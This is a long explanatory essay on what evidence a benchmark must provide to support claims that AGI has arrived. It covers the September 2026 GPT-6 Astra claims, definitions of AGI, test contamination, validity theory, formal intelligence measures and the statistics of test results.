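# What a benchmark must show to support a claim that AGI has been reached

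## The claims that AGI has arrived and the terms needed to test them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system with abilities about as broad as a person's and at about a person's level, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. Researchers and companies disagree on the exact definition. They compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark has a few dozen to a few thousand tasks, but general ability covers an open-ended range of them, so anyone who cites a score as evidence of AGI is drawing a very broad conclusion from a small sample.

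On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Much of the discussion was about Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, called the result meaningful progress towards generalization in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

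### Who claimed what

In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Axios reports that Brockman said he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling it "reasonable" to name Astra as the first AGI. His plainest statement appears in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026): "For me personally, I do think we're there."

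Brockman was less precise in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the model before Astra, Astra itself or perhaps the one after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting what people will agree to call AGI more than describing what any system can do.

Someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reproduces this account from The New Stack. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its revenue-sharing payments were once due to end when it reached AGI, but the two companies removed that condition in April 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

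OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes no claim to AGI. It describes ARC-AGI-3 and two other tests as saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer separate strong systems. The company's official account on X also avoided the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Before the briefing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and in the same conversation dismissed the word as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the Australian magazine Information Age. Headline writers nonetheless attributed Brockman's words to OpenAI. Axios put "OpenAI says" after his closing words, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also attributed the claim to the company.

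Huang's statement had no such hedge. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas; Lochmiller had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web notes that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and stands to sell it many more chips. That commercial interest does not make Huang's claim false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence. TechSpot (2026) points out that Huang had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. The two declarations cannot both be right, because Astra could not have brought AGI if AGI had already arrived. Within hours, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

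*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research association, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web disagrees in Brockman's case and says that he used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which it attributes to OpenAI's charter. The charter is worded differently, and Information Age treats the phrase as a separate OpenAI definition. Even if Brockman had it in mind, the phrase sets no threshold. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in the same magazine which humans are meant, smarter at what, and with what tools and memory. Without answers, nobody can say which test result would have shown Brockman or Huang to be mistaken.

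### Three definitions and what each would have a test sample

AGI has more than one definition, and what a test must contain depends on which one is used. The wording of OpenAI's charter below comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

| Source of the definition | What counts as AGI | What a test would have to sample |
|---|---|---|
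| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Paid work from across the economy, which the system does without step-by-step direction, with people who do that work as the comparison |
| ARC Prize | The ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can" | Skills the system does not yet have, with a measure of how much experience it needs to pick them up |
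| Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | A position on two separate scales, breadth of capability and level of performance | Many different domains, with a human yardstick in each |

OpenAI's definition is in principle the easiest to check, because records of occupations and wages already exist. GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025, partly reflects this definition. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, though Tech Trenches observes that these are one-shot tasks and fall well short of a job held for months. OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials, so the test closest to the company's own definition played no part in the public case, though the omission proves nothing about Astra. Johnson objects to the definition itself, arguing that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the target would shift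 when wages do, even if no machine changed.

ARC Prize's definition differs from OpenAI's because it concerns learning. A system already trained in every occupation but very slow to learn anything new could satisfy OpenAI's charter and fail ARC Prize's definition, while a fast learner that did not yet know any occupation would do the reverse. ARC Prize's phrase "as efficiently" also needs a unit. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, and by that count Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI long before the companies did, looks instead at data and computing power. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power on simple queries. A system can use few actions but a great deal of data, and the definition does not settle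 which of the two matters.

The DeepMind scheme, which the AGI Society lists among the proposed frameworks, rates performance and generality separately, though public argument tends to conflate them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, in Musser's example, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with those early models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, a view he and Peter Norvig set out in a 2023 essay. On that view, Astra is years too late to be the first AGI. Much of his disagreement with Bach is arguably about how high a level the term should require. A test built on the two-scale scheme would not settle that, because it would show where a system is strong or weak but leave the cut-off to whoever uses the term.

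The same score can be decent evidence of AGI under one definition and nearly irrelevant under another. ARC-AGI-3 is most relevant to ARC Prize's own definition, and even there ARC Prize concedes that the benchmark's environments, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark covers "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which is one part of human intelligence, and that no single test is likely to be enough because AGI has to be general.

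### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has five parts, and a change in any of them can move the score while the model stays the same.

The tasks are the problems to be solved, such as a mathematics question, a bug to fix or a game to work out. Test makers tend to choose tasks they can grade cheaply, so they favour problems with definite answers over work such as running a department for a year.

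The scorer is the program or person that decides whether the system has solved a task. Answers to arithmetic problems can be checked against an answer key, but open-ended answers need a judge, which may be another model. When OpenAI compared Astra with the Claude models of its rival Anthropic on a health benchmark, it used GPT-5.4, one of its own earlier models, to grade Claude's answers. That may be fair, but the result then depends on how the judge grades as well as on the model under test.

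A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools and determines what the model may carry from one step to the next. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

A benchmark score gets its meaning from a human reference, which can be built in many ways. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. This median excludes people who gave up on the level, so it represents the typical successful player rather than the typical person. ARC Prize also writes that humans can solve 100% of the environments, while TechRepublic puts the average human tester at 48%. Both figures can be right if every environment was solved by someone but most people fell short somewhere. However, "human level" is a much higher bar if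 it means 100% than if it means 48%.

The last term is the aggregate score, which combines many results into one number. On a test with ten domains, a system that solves every task in five domains and none in the rest averages 50%, and so does a system that solves half the tasks in every domain. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters for a claim about generality.

### Keeping the test out of the training data

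A model acquires its abilities from training data, which includes text, code and practice problems. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on that material. A test should show what the model can do with problems it has not practised, so developers try to keep the test tasks out of the training data. This is simple with a small data set, which they can split in half, using only one half for training. It is harder when the training data includes much of the public internet, because test questions, answers and paraphrases appear on forums and in code repositories, and outsiders can rarely search the training data for them. Contamination is the presence of such material in the data a model trained on or can look up during the test.

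One precaution is to use tasks that did not exist when the model was trained. OpenAI did something like this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark. Because exposure to old vulnerabilities might have inflated such results, OpenAI also built an internal version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original. The newer vulnerabilities may simply be harder to exploit, so the drop does not prove contamination, but it shows how much a perfect score can depend on the choice of tasks.

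The other precaution is secrecy, which comes in degrees. Test makers publish a public set so that developers can see what the tasks look like, and anyone may train on it. They do not publish a semi-private set, but they send its tasks to commercial models through an API, the interface by which outsiders use a model that runs on its owner's servers. The owner's machines therefore receive every task, and the tester has to trust the owner not to keep them. A private set never leaves the tester's control. This gives the best protection, but a company unwilling to hand over its model usually cannot take the test. ARC Prize's headline figures for Astra come from a semi-private set. No degree of secrecy fully protects tasks that closely resemble the public ones, because a developer can generate thousands of similar tasks and train on those without ever seeing the withheld ones.

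### Three conditions

For a score to support a claim of AGI, under whichever definition the speaker names, three conditions have to hold.

*Clean sampling* means that a benchmark's tasks represent the whole ability named in the definition, and that its scores vary with that ability rather than with faulty items, a flawed scorer or the test setup.

*Independence from training*: neither the test tasks nor close copies of them shaped the system that takes the test.

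*Prediction beyond the test set*: the score forecasts how well the system does on tasks that are not in the test.

A driving test shows how independence, sampling and prediction can fail separately. If the examiners publish the route, learners can rehearse it until they know every awkward junction, and the test loses its independence even if the route is a fair sample of ordinary driving. An instructor who has never seen the route but drills learners on the streets around the test centre also weakens independence, though less. If the examiners keep the route secret but hold the test in an empty car park, nobody can rehearse, but the sampling is poor because a pass is weak evidence that someone can join a motorway. Sampling also suffers if an examiner marks down every driver of an old car, because the marks then vary with something other than driving. To test prediction, the licensing office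 would have to follow drivers after the test, rather than just inspect the route, and see whether those who scored well have fewer accidents than those who barely passed.

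## Conceptual arguments: from a test score to a claim about general ability

Nobody can observe general ability directly, so people infer it from the tasks they see a system complete. Anyone who argues "this system scored 99.9% on the benchmark, so it is AGI" is starting from results on one set of tasks with one harness. They must assume that the system would do about as well on fresh tasks of the same kind, and that it solved the original tasks with the ability the test makers had in mind. They must also assume that this ability is the one named in the definition of AGI, or a good stand-in for it, and that the level is high enough. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion does not follow, however accurate the score is.

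### Claim, evidence and the gap between them

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) check such inferences by starting from the claim rather than the test. Their main example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Suppose a system solves olympiad problems accurately. One person concludes that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, and another that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. Both cite the same evidence, but the second claim goes much further beyond it. Human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and monitoring one's own thinking, and olympiad results provide little evidence about these.

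Salaudeen and colleagues consider the textbook claim reasonable because they think olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. The overlap is probably smaller than they suggest, since the organisers choose problems that can be solved with school mathematics. Even the modest claim therefore needs to be checked, but it is easy to test the system on the textbook.

Textbook accuracy is what psychologists call a criterion, something a tester can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract property that a tester can only infer from its effects. If olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, a user who only wants textbook answers doesn't have to care whether "reasoning" or "pattern recognition" produced them, but someone who claims that the system can reason does. The definitions of AGI differ in the same way. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to a criterion,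 because an employer could in principle, at great expense, give a system the work and compare its results with people's. ARC Prize defines AGI by the ability to acquire any skill, which is a construct.

There is a similar gap with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Experts wrote the questions and do better on them than non-experts, which supports the claim that a high-scoring system can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers have also presented GPQA scores as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning", a claim that requires much more evidence. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), in which members of the same team condensed their method for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. For Brockman's and Huang's statements, even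 the first question is hard to answer.

### Content, criterion and construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they also wanted to measure things they couldn't observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A score can therefore be valid for one purpose but not another.

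To establish content validity, a tester defines a universe of items and samples from it systematically. A spelling test has content validity if its words are a fair sample of the words on the syllabus. Content validity covers most of what clean sampling requires.

Researchers assess criterion validity by comparing test scores with an independent measure of the outcome that matters. The comparison is predictive if the outcome comes later and concurrent if both measurements happen at about the same time. An employer may not care how well applicants move blocks around, but a block test is still useful if its scores predict how well they will do the job. Requiring benchmark scores to predict performance beyond the test set is a requirement for criterion validity.

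Construct validity becomes necessary when nobody accepts any universe of items or any single criterion as an adequate definition of the property being measured. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under electric shock and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. A measure of ambition should correlate with career aims, so the investigators can fairly safely reject that explanation.

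Cronbach and Meehl call the theory behind such a test a nomological network, a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. For example, temperature began as the feeling that some objects are hotter than others. Thermometers roughly agreed with that feeling, but they also gave steadier melting points and a nearly linear relation to gas pressure, and physicists eventually trusted them over the feeling. An equivalent network for general ability in machines might predict that a system with a high score will learn unfamiliar software quickly and recover from its own mistakes over weeks of work. Salaudeen and colleagues say AI evaluation is missing an explicit network of this kind.

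Public validation also depends on agreement about the theoretical network that defines a concept. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two people, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Disputes over AGI often have this form. A test that rewards a system for handling open-ended requests might satisfy Agüera y Arcas, but it would not measure how much data and computing power the system needed, which matters to Bach.

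Their discussion of coaching is relevant to independence from training. A test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but a poor one if coaching raises only the scores. Similarly, training an AI model on tasks that resemble a benchmark damages the benchmark's validity to the extent that the gains do not extend beyond the benchmark.

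Validity is also a matter of degree. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a proposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variation the two tests share, so at least 16% of the variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a practical puzzle that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower limit for the relevant proportion. The relevant proportion is then between 36% and 84%. That range is wide, but it is more informative than calling the test "validated".

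### Skill that training data can buy

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of benchmarks, thinks that most AI tests measure the wrong construct. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he uses chess as an example. No one is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned the game using a general ability to learn, which could also be used to acquire many other skills. A chess program's skill isn't evidence of such an ability, because its programmers may have supplied the knowledge themselves. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can get a system to any level of skill at a task, so its skill reveals little about how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

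Chollet argues that people who accuse critics of moving the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds are confusing a process with its product. Writing a program that plays chess takes intelligence, but that intelligence belongs to the researchers who wrote it.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, and he gives the definition a mathematical form. A learning system encounters situations from a task, responds, receives feedback and updates itself. It then produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it can do on that task, which faces new situations in an evaluation phase. Chollet measures information by algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a string of symbols, H(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and H(a|b) is the length of the shortest program that prints a when it has b as an input. In slightly simplified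 notation, the intelligence of a system over a set of tasks is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T and scope | A task, and the set of tasks over which the measure takes an average |
| θ<sub>T</sub> | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| ω<sub>T</sub> | The value the evaluator places on solving it |
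| C and P<sub>C</sub> | A curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and the probability of that curriculum |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty: how far the solution must go beyond what worked in training |
| P | Priors: the share of the solution already present in the system before training |
| E | Experience: the relevant and new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution |

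Generalisation difficulty (GD) compares the shortest program that solves the task in evaluation with the shortest program that did perfectly in training. It is the fraction of the evaluation program that someone would still have to write, given the training program and the starting system. (Chollet describes this as the fraction "explained" by the training solution, but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained.) He illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is labelled False and the point at 0.15 is labelled True, so the rule "positive numbers are True" fits both. The rule fails in evaluation because a third point, at −0.1, is also True. A longer program that stored the training points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. If the simplest rule from training also works in evaluation, GD is zero and the task adds nothing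 to the measure, however impressive the performance looks.

The denominator adds what the system already knew about the task (its priors) to what it learned (its experience). Suppose two systems reliably solve a task with GD = 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The second learns more slowly and needs experience of 1.1, so its ratio is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. A benchmark that records only final skill would score them equally, whereas Chollet's measure rates the first four times as high. The sum over curricula further lowers the result for a system that reaches the required level only some of the time.

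Nobody can calculate this for a commercial model. Algorithmic complexity is not computable, and outsiders cannot make even a rough estimate of P because they do not know what the training data contained. Counting actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, measures at most some of the experience a system gains during the test, and none of what it had already learned about similar games.

Chollet's definition of intelligence is also open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet does not present his definition as the one true one, and he accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when people want the system only to do that task as specified. A supporter of OpenAI's charter can therefore argue that if a system does most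 paid work better than people, an employer has little reason to care how much data that took. But jobs change, and a system whose skills came from exhaustive preparation may not keep up with them. A test for the charter's definition would still need some tasks for which nobody had prepared the system.

### A weighted sum over every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a different measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), based on how well an agent performs rather than on how it learned. Their informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent takes actions, and an environment returns observations and a numerical reward. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this format. The formal version is

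$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ), which Chollet writes as H, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

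Legg and Hutter illustrate the formula with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue gets a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight because chess takes many bits to describe, and it gets little reward anywhere else. Its universal intelligence is lower than that of a simple program that records its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed in a table, because that program does slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

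The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person predicts 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason this way to do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the mathematical definition. Chollet disagrees with them on a related point. In his account, a system that always produces the simplest program consistent with past data can succeed only where GD is zero, because preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program.

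The two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for training data or built-in knowledge, so a system that starts out competent in many environments scores high. In Chollet's formula, that prior competence lowers the score because it raises P (priors) and lowers GD (generalization difficulty).

Neither formula can be applied directly, because both require finding the shortest program that produces a given output. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to run every shorter program and see what it prints. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can tell which ones, so a searcher can keep finding shorter programs without ever being sure of having found the shortest. Legg and Hutter's formula also sums over infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable"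 in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build.

One way to make the complexity computable is to count a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test does this for letter sequences. It assigns a complexity of 9 to "a, d, g, j", where the next letter is m, and higher values to less obvious patterns. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test by 2007, but they criticised the C-Test because it only requires predicting sequences, not acting. A tester who replaces the ideal measure with a computable one has again chosen a particular set of tasks, and has to defend that choice.

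### No agreed population of tasks

Nobody has a list of all tasks from which to draw a benchmark, the way a pollster can draw 1,000 voters from an electoral register to estimate the views of a whole country. It is also unclear how to count tasks. Translating a letter could be one task, or one for each pair of languages, and the choice changes the average score. The same system could look close to human level on a list that divides office work finely and far below it on one that divides manual work finely.

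Legg and Hutter define a population but give the most weight to its simplest members, which may not resemble anything people do. Chollet lets the evaluator choose the scope and the value of each task, and recommends high values for tasks that matter to people. A test for OpenAI's definition could sample from records of occupations and wages. These choices are all workable, but each is partly a decision about what AGI means, so two careful testers could draw fair samples from different populations and reach opposite conclusions.

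Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) go further in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, arguing that no data set can measure general ability. Their title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms follow no system, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They compare the museum to two influential benchmarks, ImageNet for recognising objects in pictures and GLUE for understanding language.

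Raji and colleagues call collections such as GLUE and ImageNet "samples of convenience". GLUE's creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing, awkward formats and room for systems to improve. The eight or nine remaining tasks were all in English and did not systematically cover the skills needed to understand a language. ImageNet took its categories from an existing dictionary-like database, and 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues also cite a precedent for the claims of September 2026. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that one of its models had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

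Raji and colleagues explicitly set AGI aside and write about narrower ideas such as general language understanding. But if a finite data set cannot represent all of language understanding, it can hardly represent a broader ability that includes it. They do not think larger benchmarks would help, since a larger benchmark would still not cover everything.

The best reply is that every test is finite, but science regularly supports general claims with limited observations. A good school examination covers a small part of a syllabus and is still informative about the rest. Cronbach and Meehl make the point more exactly with Edward Strong's questionnaire, which scores people's interests against those of many occupations. If researchers followed thirty of its scales for years and every one predicted careers as the theory said it should, Cronbach and Meehl think it would be quibbling to deny that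 this gives any confidence in the thirty-first. The evidence for the untested scale is the theory's record of many varied and correct predictions. Raji and colleagues leave some room for this reply when they write that legitimate tests of general cognitive ability would use tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of that ability, which is a standard that a benchmark could meet.

The reply defeats the claim that no finite test could support a conclusion about general ability. It does not justify drawing that conclusion from a test made of convenient tasks. Anyone who claims AGI must still provide a lot of evidence, because successful predictions about closely similar tasks add little. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) repeat the criticism of actual practice for current language models and cite a review of 445 benchmarks, more than half of which rested on a contested definition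 or on none.

### Tests validated on people

Many AI benchmarks get their credibility from human tests. Even if people who do well on an examination are usually capable in other ways, drawing the same conclusion about a machine with the same mark requires measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if members with the same level of the tested ability have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they belong to. Without this property, equal scores from a person and a machine do not indicate equal ability.

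Psychologists worry about invariance even between groups of people, for instance when a question about ability also depends on familiarity with one culture. People differ from machines much more than they differ from each other. Legg and Hutter point out that an IQ test assumes the test-taker is not just a collection of specialised algorithms for answering common IQ questions. Testers don't need to check this assumption for people, but a computer could be such a collection, with one routine for number sequences and another for verbal analogies, and could achieve a respectable IQ while being almost useless at anything else.

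An IQ test can use a few dozen puzzles to estimate a broad ability because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. People have similar brains and learn their skills within a lifetime from limited experience, so this correlation need not hold for AI systems whose developers decide which skills to train. Salaudeen and colleagues present a network of such correlations for human intelligence, based on the Wechsler scales (a standard set of IQ tests), and warn that it does not necessarily carry over to artificial general intelligence.

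Lack of invariance can also make a machine look worse than it is. A model that handles images badly may still be good at the reasoning a question was meant to test. ARC Prize's human baseline shows how people perform on its environments, but it cannot establish that people and models use the same ability to solve them. That would take other evidence, such as finding that the environments people find hard are also hard for models, and that models that do well on them also learn other new things quickly.

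### What 55 passes out of 55 can show

Even if a benchmark measures the right property, its size limits what a perfect score can establish. Suppose a tester draws 55 tasks at random from a large population and the system solves them all. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the system fails a proportion p of the population, and the draws are independent, the chance of 55 passes in a row is (1 − p)<sup>55</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

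$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/55} \approx 0.053$$

The upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 5.3%. A system with a higher failure rate would produce a perfect run less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation of the bound, here 5.5%. To lower the bound to 1%, the tester would need 299 passes without a failure, and to lower it to 0.1%, nearly 3,000.

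Many jobs consist of long chains of tasks. With a failure rate of 5.3% per task, a system would complete 50 tasks in a row without a mistake only about 7% of the time.

The bound also depends on how the tester chose the tasks. If the 55 tasks are 11 designs with five variants each, and a system that solves one variant always solves the other four, the test contains only 11 independent observations and the bound rises to about 24%. It rises much further when the claim covers kinds of task that the test left out. If the tested kind makes up a fifth of the tasks that the definition of AGI covers, the system might fail every task in the other four-fifths, and its overall failure rate could be as high as 81% (a fifth of 5.3%, plus 80%). Adding more tasks of the same kind would barely change that figure.

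### Why a failure can refute what a pass cannot prove

A pass is good evidence for AGI only if systems without general ability would usually fail. We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how strong the evidence is. Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that a system is AGI, under some stated definition, and that an AGI would pass 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be AGI, and 95 of those would pass. How many of the other 900 would pass depends on how easily a system can pass without general ability.

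| Share of non-AGI systems that pass | Chance of AGI after a pass | Chance of AGI after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 of 545, or 17% | 5 of 455, or 1.1% |
| 5% | 95 of 140, or 68% | 5 of 860, or 0.6% |

In both rows, a failure reduces the chance that the system is an AGI from 10% to about 1% or less. A pass raises it to 17% in one row and 68% in the other. A failure is strong evidence mainly because an AGI is assumed to have a 95% chance of passing. The strength of a pass depends on how often systems that are not AGIs also pass, which is hard to know because there may be many ways to succeed at a fixed set of tasks. A failure can therefore come close to refuting a claim of AGI even when a pass on the same test would leave the claim open.

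The asymmetry disappears if the test is unfair to capable systems. Suppose faulty questions or an unsuitable harness mean that an AGI would pass only 60% of the time, while half of the other systems still pass. A failure then lowers the chance that the system is an AGI only from 10% to about 8%. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a result that contradicts a prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed. Anyone who says a failure refutes a claim of AGI has to rule out the first and third.

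Several independent tests can together support a claim that one alone cannot. If half of non-AGI systems would pass each of five such tests, passing all five raises the chance that a system is AGI from 10% to about 73%, slightly higher than a single pass on the stricter test would. But if one cause, such as training on benchmark-style puzzles, lets a system pass all five, the five passes are little better evidence than one.

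Training on close copies of the test tasks has the same kind of effect on a single benchmark. It makes systems without general ability more likely to pass, which increases the figure in the table's first column. If that figure rises from 5% to 50%, the chance of AGI given a pass falls from 68% to 17%, even though the tasks and the score are the same.

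## Mathematical results: testing a model that may have seen the test

The calculation that 55 passes out of 55 imply a failure rate of at most 5.3% depends on the developer not having had the 55 tasks while building the system. If the developer did have them, a system with a failure rate close to 100% could get the same perfect score. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly what a tester can still learn in that situation, and how a test becomes less useful even when its tasks stay secret.

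### Why a fresh random sample works

Suppose a developer has finished a model and its weights no longer change. Its true accuracy, s, is the chance that it solves a task drawn at random from some population. A tester now draws m tasks independently. For this model each task is like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability s, and the average of many tosses settles near s. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the measured accuracy ŝ misses by α or more:

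$$P(|\hat{s} - s| \ge \alpha) \le 2e^{-2\alpha^2 m}$$

To get within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 740 tasks. This number depends on neither the size of the population nor how the model works, so the tester can treat the model as a black box.

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model that was fixed before the test tasks were drawn. A developer who gets the 740 tasks first could build a model that stores their answers and fails on everything else. If the population contains a million equally likely tasks, the model's true accuracy is 0.07%, but its test score is 100%. The inequality still holds for each such model considered on its own, since that model would score near zero on almost any random sample. But the developer sees the sample first and then picks the one model that scores perfectly on it. Publishing more tasks doesn't help, because the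 developer can store those answers too.

### Lauren and Evelyn

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, studies what a tester can do when nobody can rule out that the model has seen the test. The paper describes a game between a learner, Lauren, and an evaluator, Evelyn, who both receive the same random sample of tasks with correct answers. Lauren may use the sample and anything else she knows to build any model. Evelyn sees only the model's outputs on the sample and must estimate its score on the whole population of tasks the sample came from. Her method must work for every model Lauren could have built, including one that memorised the sample. The game covers any score that is an average over individual tasks, such as accuracy or the rate of invented web addresses.

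Whether Evelyn can succeed depends on how the probability is spread over the tasks. Talwar calls a distribution *amenable* if short lists of tasks cover most of it. More exactly, for each number t there is a set of at most t tasks such that a random draw falls outside the set with probability at most a<sub>t</sub>, and a<sub>t</sub> approaches zero as t grows.

His main example is the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th commonest case has a probability proportional to 1/i<sup>θ</sup>. For an exponent θ above 1, the t commonest cases leave at most 1/t<sup>θ−1</sup> uncovered. With θ = 2 and t = 100 that is 1/100, so a list of 100 cases misses at most 1% of what comes up. (The exact figure is about 0.6%.) Flatter distributions look very different:

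| Distribution | Probability left uncovered by the 100 commonest cases |
|---|---|
| Zipf, exponent 2, unlimited cases | at most 1% |
| Zipf, exponent 1, a million cases | about 64% |
| A million equally likely cases | 99.99% |

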